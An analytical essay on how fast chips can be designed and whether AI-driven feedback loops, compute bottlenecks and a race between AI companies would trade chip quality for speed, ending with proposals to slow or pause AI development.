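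The 130 weeks seem to include manufacturing. CIO's *DARPA wants low-power chips that handle high-impact applications* (2015) describes the two and a half years as the time to design and fabricate a chip, and a chart presented by DARPA (2018) is labelled the same way. CIO also says the programme would shorten the design cycle tenfold, but going from 130 weeks to 30 is only a 4.3-fold reduction. I-Connect007's *Accelerating Design Times for High-Performance Systems-on-Chip* says that CERTUS, a CRAFT project, aimed to design a system-on-chip in 16 weeks, five of them for physical design. That leaves 14 of the 30 weeks for fabrication. If fabrication also took 14 of the original 130 weeks, design would have to become about seven times as fast, which is closer to the tenfold claim.

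CRAFT relied mainly on reuse and portability. DARPA wanted design frameworks that engineers could adapt quickly to a new factory, and a shared store of methods and circuits. Gupta, the principal investigator of CERTUS, said this was hard because analog parts, custom datapaths and the exploration of alternatives can take half of design and verification time, and engineers build the tool flows by hand for one process.

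Part of the money went towards access to factories. In August 2017 DARPA added $8.2 million to a contract with the University of Southern California for shared manufacturing services on advanced transistors, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *USC, DARPA zero-in on technologies for high-end military integrated circuit* (2017). That is more than a quarter of CRAFT's planned budget. DARPA does not appear to have published a measured comparison between a complete chip designed in 30 weeks and a similar one designed in 130, so it is unclear how much of the target CRAFT reached or how much PPA suffered as a result.

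A later, more ambitious DARPA programme, Intelligent Design of Electronic Assets (IDEA), sought software that could turn a design into a finished layout within 24 hours without human involvement. Its main result is OpenROAD, a free, open-source layout system from a team led by Kahng. OpenROAD can take a small design from RTL to layout without manual work, and engineers and students have used it for many chips, mostly on older processes.

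OpenROAD's layouts generally have worse power, performance and area than those from commercial tools, particularly on advanced processes. Its users often accept this because they couldn't afford commercial licences or a layout team. Their alternative is often to have no chip at all, much as it was for military engineers.

In the CERTUS plan, replacing five weeks of physical design with a perfect 24-hour layout tool would cut the design from 16 weeks to about 11, and the whole project from 30 weeks to 25. To get the full benefit, the tool's layout would have to be as good as the one engineers could have produced in those five weeks. If the chip were 10% slower, the loss would be about twice the gain from the time saved, by the 1% rule.

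### What the fast projects had in common

| Case | Time to tapeout | Design size | Quality given up | What made it fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASICMiner | About 3 months | One hashing circuit at 130 nm | Used over nine times the energy per guess of a chip released months later | Repeated structure, an old process, weak competition |
| Jalapeño | 16 months, 9 of them from first RTL | About 840 mm² at 3 nm | Training, 3D stacking, a fifth of the second version's efficiency | Repeated slices, XLS and AI, Broadcom's engineers, money |
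| Nvidia's yearly releases | Not public | Close to the largest printable die | A new architecture in alternate years only | Overlapping teams, money |
| CRAFT | 16 weeks (CERTUS target) | Mixed-signal system-on-chip | None allowed | Reuse and portable designs |
| IDEA and OpenROAD | Layout in 24 hours (target) | Mostly small chips | PPA, compared with commercial tools | Automation without manual improvement |

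Mining chips are the clearest example of why a designer might prefer speed. A miner who wanted more computing power could buy more copies of the same chip, so a larger design had little value. In the model of size against delay, better tools shorten the schedule in this case. Jalapeño shares part of this advantage, since its engineers could fill a huge die by copying one slice. A company can build a large chip quickly when most of the silicon needs no new design.

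Copying a small circuit many times didn't guarantee a fast design. BitFury did this too, but it spent more effort designing the circuit, because any saving was repeated in every chip it sold. ASICMiner could skip that work in 2012 because its competitors were graphics processors. OpenAI had to compete with Nvidia's latest chips, so it used AI to improve its circuits until the RTL freeze and sent a second version to the factory within months.

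## Would an AI race turn design productivity into speed, and would that matter for a takeoff?

OpenAI designs processors to run its models and uses its models to help design processors. If better AI leads to better chips and better chips lead to better AI, progress in both could accelerate. A takeoff is a period of very fast, self-reinforcing AI progress. In a software-driven takeoff, AI improves AI software on roughly fixed hardware, so the pace of chip design matters much less than in a takeoff that needs new chips.

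### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call the figures in the table very rough.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delays | Chance that the loop accelerates on its own | Room for growth in effective compute |
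| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Improves training methods, data and the programs around a model | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips, manufacturing processes and factory machines | Months to fit new technology into factories, and many months to make enough chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

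A loop accelerates if each step takes less time than the one before. That happens when doubling the research effort more than doubles the output, because the next round then starts with more than twice the resources. Davidson and colleagues estimate that doubling the research effort on AI software produces about 1.2 doublings of output, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For hardware, doubling all research inputs has historically produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. They expect fewer doublings from increasing only the thinking, since hardware research also needs laboratories and equipment.

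Chip design belongs to the chip technology loop, along with TSMC's manufacturing processes and the lithography machines made by ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are the most advanced. Design is the quickest part of the loop because a factory can often start on a new chip design without changing its equipment, whereas a new lithography machine has to be built and installed. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect AI companies to turn to chip design once the quicker gains from software run out.

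### Why a software-driven takeoff needs no new chips

An AI company can get more from the processors it already owns by improving its software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the computing needed for a given result halves about every six months. They then suppose that AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the company could use its training processors to run many automated researchers. They estimate probably hundreds of thousands of copies for a leading model of 2025, and many millions within a few years. Efficiency might then double roughly every month or two.

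The first such systems could be much less productive than an equal number of human experts. If a copy needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the computation needed to match an expert to fall quickly after that.

In their toy model, progress can either speed up or fizzle out. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the next doubling takes only three papers and the one after that 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, which physical limits would prevent.

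Progress accelerates if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate for image recognition in which efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research, which is enough for acceleration, but the plausible range was 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate covers years when people did the research and had growing computing power, so it is unclear whether it would hold for millions of automated researchers with no new processors.

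### Would fixed compute stop it?

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a software-driven acceleration would last only until experiments ran short of compute, after which companies would have to do the physical work of obtaining more processors. In AI, both experimental compute and software efficiency have been growing three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other software fields. Epoch AI thinks this suggests that experiments contribute a lot to progress. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme perhaps five times as fast.

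Economists describe the problem with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is above 1, more researchers can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. With researchers *L* and compute *K* starting out equally important,

research effort = [(*K*ᵖ + *L*ᵖ) ÷ 2]^(1 ÷ *p*), where *p* = 1 − 1 ÷ *σ*

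The table shows how much research effort rises when the number of researchers grows and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | No limit |

Epoch AI uses 0.7 as an example because it is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, Epoch expects a software-driven takeoff to stall before efficiency improves tenfold. But it knows of no good estimate for AI research, so the comparison with manufacturing is only a reason for caution.

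Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, they were replacing people with compute, and the elasticity is 2.58. But if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the price of one experiment rose faster than salaries. The companies still spent a larger share of their money on experiments, which implies that they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate is then −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

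The same data therefore support both the top and bottom rows of the table. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, and they assume that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training in every year. If the true ratio was constant but different, their estimates wouldn't change, but both could be wrong if the ratio shifted over time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group that published Eth and Davidson's report, accepts that compute bottlenecks are the best objection to their scenario.

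*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much AI research productivity must rise, per point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. This avoids having to choose an elasticity. The index combines many benchmarks, and a 2.7-fold increase in training compute has raised the score by about 6.5 points. The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so that a 1% increase in effort brings a 1% increase in efficiency. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if each point raises research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

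Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9%. They base this on a 2026 report by Anthropic's engineers that AI made them four times as productive, and on the 16 points Anthropic's models had gained since early 2025, when the benefit was probably close to nothing. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One of the estimates they list for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% gain.

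Cunningham and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. In a note for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors wrote that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

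### How soon could better hardware follow better AI?

If compute turns out to be the limit, the speed of the chip technology loop matters. Davidson and colleagues don't list design time among its delays, presumably because AI would by then be doing the design work. They write that factories can start on a new design within weeks, but making enough chips takes longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so they estimate that it takes about a year to make as many chips as already exist. A company that doubles its stock of chips in a year doubles its computing power if the new chips use the old design. If they are twice as fast, its computing power triples, but only at the end of that year.

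Past chip projects suggest allowing more time between a finished design and the first useful chips. Tesla took 11 months to go from a finished design to a qualified chip, and OpenAI expected 13 months between Jalapeño's tapeout and its first deployment. These schedules suggest that new hardware would follow better AI by most of a year even if AI could design a chip instantly. This is this reference's own inference, since the works on takeoff don't use such schedules.

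The delay matters little in a short takeoff. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60% that a software-driven takeoff would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Even a hurried chip that engineers began designing at the start would take 50 weeks to arrive. If software efficiency doubled every two months throughout, it would have improved about 50-fold by then.

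In a longer takeoff, chip schedules matter a great deal. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several areas of research that help one another, with higher economic output paying for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in the model, within six years. That is enough time for three consecutive chip projects of 90 weeks each, or six of 50 weeks.

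### Will AI researchers behave like chip designers?

Chip companies used better tools mainly to build larger chips. By analogy, AI companies in a software-driven takeoff might use more productive researchers to run more ambitious experiments. None of the works on takeoff discussed here makes this comparison, though several contain evidence for the inference.

Eth and Davidson describe the same choice in AI. When training becomes more efficient, a company can make a model that is as good as the last one but cheaper, as OpenAI mostly did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, or a more capable model at the same or greater cost, as it did with GPT-4. They observe that developers are generally much more excited by the more capable model. Training times are consistent with this preference. If efficiency triples each year, a company could train a model in one month that took three months a year earlier, and in ten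 days a year after that. But Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model still took about three months in 2025.

This matters for Eth and Davidson's argument because they discuss two obstacles, long training runs and fixed compute. They answer that more efficient algorithms could make training runs and experiments shorter over time. Companies would have to use the efficiency gains to finish runs sooner, which they have mostly not done so far. If runs still take three months, a company can train only two or three new AI models in sequence during the toy model's eight months. It could still improve each one between runs with better prompts and further training.

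Past automation of research also gives the chip analogy some support. Epoch AI notes that software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools have automated large parts of research without an explosion in scientific progress. Its explanation is that other tasks remained manual. On the chip analogy, the reason would be that researchers took on harder problems. Both explanations could be true, as they could for software developers, who released only slightly more often after AI multiplied the amount of code they produced.

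But the analogy with chip design is weaker here, because a more ambitious AI project contributes to a takeoff even if it takes as long as before. A larger chip is mainly a better product, while a more capable model can also do better research. If a company trains a new model every three months and each one doubles the efficiency of its software, efficiency rises 16-fold in a year. If each model brings a tenfold gain, efficiency rises 10,000-fold. A takeoff could therefore happen even if AI researchers, like chip designers, used their productivity gains for more ambitious projects rather than shorter ones.

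AI researchers have had a growing supply of compute, as chip designers had of transistors. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If this is a fixed property of the algorithms, progress would stall without more compute. They suggest another explanation, that researchers developed algorithms for large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. In the model of size against delay, this is like a chip that has reached its maximum useful size, so all further productivity gains go into speed.

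A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Such figures show how quickly AI research is changing, but not whether the gains shorten the development cycle or make each new model a larger step. AI companies could show which is happening by publishing the length of their development cycles, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists among the things researchers should track to tell whether AI progress is amplifying itself.

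### What a race does to a chip's schedule

A race between AI companies would make delay more expensive. In the model of size against delay, raising the cost of delay from 1% to 5% of a chip's value per week cuts the best design time from 50 weeks to ten, but the resulting chip is a fifth the size and has about 45% of the performance.

The 5% is an assumption, but it is close to an estimate cited by Davidson and colleagues that effective compute at the leading companies grows about tenfold a year, or 4.5% a week. Much of that growth comes from better software and higher spending, so a chip's value may fall more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's stock of AI computing power, or 2.3% a week. The table uses all three rates and adds an assumed 40 weeks for fabrication and testing, slightly less than Tesla needed. Size and performance are relative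 to the first row.

| Cost of delay per week | Design productivity | Best design time | Chip size | Performance | Generation time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Today's | 50 weeks | 1 | 1 | 90 weeks |
| 2.3% | Today's | 22 weeks | 0.44 | 0.66 | 62 weeks |
| 5% | Today's | 10 weeks | 0.2 | 0.45 | 50 weeks |
| 1% | 10 times | 50 weeks | 10 | 3.2 | 90 weeks |
| 5% | 10 times | 10 weeks | 2 | 1.4 | 50 weeks |

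The race makes design five times as fast, but the customer gets the chip only 1.8 times as fast. Four-fifths of the remaining wait comes after tapeout, so a company in a hurry would then gain more by paying the factory for priority or avoiding a respin than by speeding up design further.

Better tools still lead to a larger chip rather than a shorter schedule. With tools ten times as productive, a company in the race designs a chip twice the size of the original in a fifth of the time. Without better tools, it has to accept a worse chip. The smaller chip is worth more than the 50-week one only if delay costs more than about 2% a week.

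The loss of performance is probably overstated for AI processors. Their engineers design one slice and copy it many times, so a fifth as much new logic doesn't have to mean a fifth as much silicon. A customer can also connect more chips, though communication between them adds some overhead. On the other hand, in the model, verification and layout shrink in proportion to the design, and a real team might not be able to finish any advanced chip in ten weeks.

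### Would a race favour speed or capability?

The case for speed is strongest if the racers want to reach a fixed goal first, such as enough computing power to train a particular model. The goal then sets a maximum useful size, so better tools shorten the schedule. Davidson and colleagues argue that in a software-driven takeoff, the company with the most chips and the best algorithms could pull far ahead. Computing power that arrives a few months late might then be of little use. OpenAI's decision to send Jalapeño to the factory and improve its efficiency in a second version fits this case.

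If the companies are instead racing to stay ahead of one another, with no finish line, the answer depends on how much they lose by delay. In the model, a stronger preference among buyers for the best chip doesn't change the best schedule. It only increases the penalty for missing that schedule, whether a company finishes too late or settles for too small a chip, so a race can become more intense without making companies hurry.

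Shortages of electricity and packaging capacity also favour better chips over faster designs. A company with a fixed supply of electricity gets 25% more computing from Jalapeño's second version than from its first, and finishing a design sooner doesn't increase that supply. When packaging capacity is scarce, each packaged chip should do as much work as possible. An AI company also has to keep a processor for years to recover its cost, so the losses from a rushed design last much longer than the weeks saved.

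A company with enough money can avoid part of the choice by running overlapping projects, one quick and one ambitious. Better design tools would help it staff both.

### Calls to slow down

Some AI companies have also questioned whether they should race at all. According to the *Recursive R&D Atlas*, a website that tracks the automation of AI research, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that laboratories explore a coordinated option to slow or pause development if the risks rise, but acknowledged that compliance would be difficult to verify. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the concern is that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control of it.

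If companies agreed to slow down and trusted one another to do so, a late chip would lose less of its value. If it lost 1% a week, the best design time would return to 50 weeks. If companies agreed but didn't trust one another, each would have a reason to keep designing chips quickly in case the agreement failed. Public opposition could have a similar effect to an agreement. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance, and companies have no reason to rush a chip if there is no data centre to put it in.

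The scope of a pause would also matter. If companies stopped training new models for a year but kept designing and making chips, a processor begun on the first day and designed in ten weeks would be ready after 50 weeks, just before training resumed. The companies would then return to AI research with better hardware, which could speed up some of the postponed progress. An agreement that also covered chips would avoid this, but it would have to include companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which make chips for many other customers.
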